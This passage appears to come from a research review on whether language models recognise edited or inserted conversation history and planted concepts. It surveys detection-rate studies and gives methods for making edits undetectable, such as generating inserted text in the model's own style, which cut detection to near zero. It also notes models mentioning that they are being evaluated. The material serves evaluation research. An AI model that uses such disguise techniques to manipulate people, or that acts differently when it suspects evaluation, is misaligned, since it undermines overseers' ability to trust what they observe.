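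Most later work has examined a different experiment by Lindsey, in which models had to report whether anyone had planted a concept in their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, though the signal weakened in the final layers. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open-weight models and found that planting a concept also pushed them towards "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the push was about as large as on the question about planted concepts. A researcher who had published a rival study objected that the planted concept had stayed active while the models answered, and that switching it off before they answer avoids much of the problem.

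*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook this for a planted concept, so they may detect only that something is unusual. This objection is weaker for the inserted word, because a model that detected only something unusual should have become more suspicious after the concept was planted, but Opus 4.1 became less suspicious.

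### Histories and newer models

The newest models tested by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are several generations old, so the study's detection rates may be a poor guide to current models. Recent Claude models also reject a partly written assistant turn, which rules out two of the study's three edits. The remaining one, editing earlier turns, is the one Opus 4.5 flagged least often. But where the API strips out the reasoning after an edit, the missing reasoning could be a clue. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being evaluated, which is a related ability but doesn't measure whether it recognises inserted text.

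Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied late-2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that a model writes differently when another model wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. A program trained to recognise models by their style could tell DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. This fell to 72% when DeepSeek took over after four turns by Sonnet, because DeepSeek had started to write like Sonnet. Across ten pairs of models, the influence was still present six turns later. Rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style made the new replies more like that model's, so style was an important part of the cause.

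When a model imitates an inserted history, its later turns match that history. This could make the history harder to recognise as inserted as the conversation goes on, although Tian did not test that. Text the model writes after an edit is also not a reliable sample of its usual style.

Even a model's own history changes its answers. When Tian asked Gemma 3 27B for a random digit, it chose 3 in 94% of new conversations, but after a long conversation of its own it usually chose 7 (77%). A researcher who compares a long edited history with a short fresh prompt could mistake this drift for an effect of the edit. Tian recommends comparing responses only with others that follow the same history. The histories in an editing experiment have to differ, so the closest equivalent is to compare the edited history with an unedited one of the same length on the same task.

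### Making edits harder to notice

The best source of inserted text is the model's own runs. If the researcher needs the agent to have deleted a file, they can copy the deletion from a run in which it deleted one. When no such run exists, they can show the model several of its own responses and have it write the new text in the same style. When Wang and colleagues tried this with five examples, Opus 4.5's detection rates for the three kinds of edit fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Rejection also fell, but by less.

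Having another model imitate the style is riskier. In the test with 198 conversations, several models found imitations and paraphrases slightly more suspicious than ordinary text from a different model. A researcher who uses an imitation should at least check that its length, punctuation and layout match those of genuine turns.

The researcher should also read the raw request that reaches the API, because the transcript viewer may hide tags. Unedited histories should go through the same saving and reloading as edited ones, so that any trace of the software appears in both. As a control, the researcher can replace a turn with another one the model wrote for the same context, in which it makes the same choice. If this changes the behaviour, replacing text has an effect of its own.

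A model may disown inserted reasoning because it recognises the edit or because it objects to the content. To help tell which, the researcher can insert reasoning that favours deletion into some of the file-deleting agent's runs and reasoning that favours asking permission into others. If the agent disowns only the reasoning that favours deletion, it may be objecting to the content. If it disowns both equally often, and rarely disowns its own reasoning, it is probably recognising the edit.

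Researchers should use separate copies of the context to ask the model whether it wrote the text, and should ask only after the behaviour they want to measure. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 about prefills beforehand, it flagged 24 to 28 percentage points more of the opposing edits and rejected 17 to 45 points more. It also abandoned more of its unedited answers, 12% instead of 1% when the answer was in an earlier turn. Researchers should try several wordings of the question, include unedited histories to measure false alarms, and report both how often the model flags the edit and how often it departs from it. A low detection rate limits how much explicit suspicion could have distorted the result, but the model may still have responded to unfamiliar wording without identifying it as foreign.
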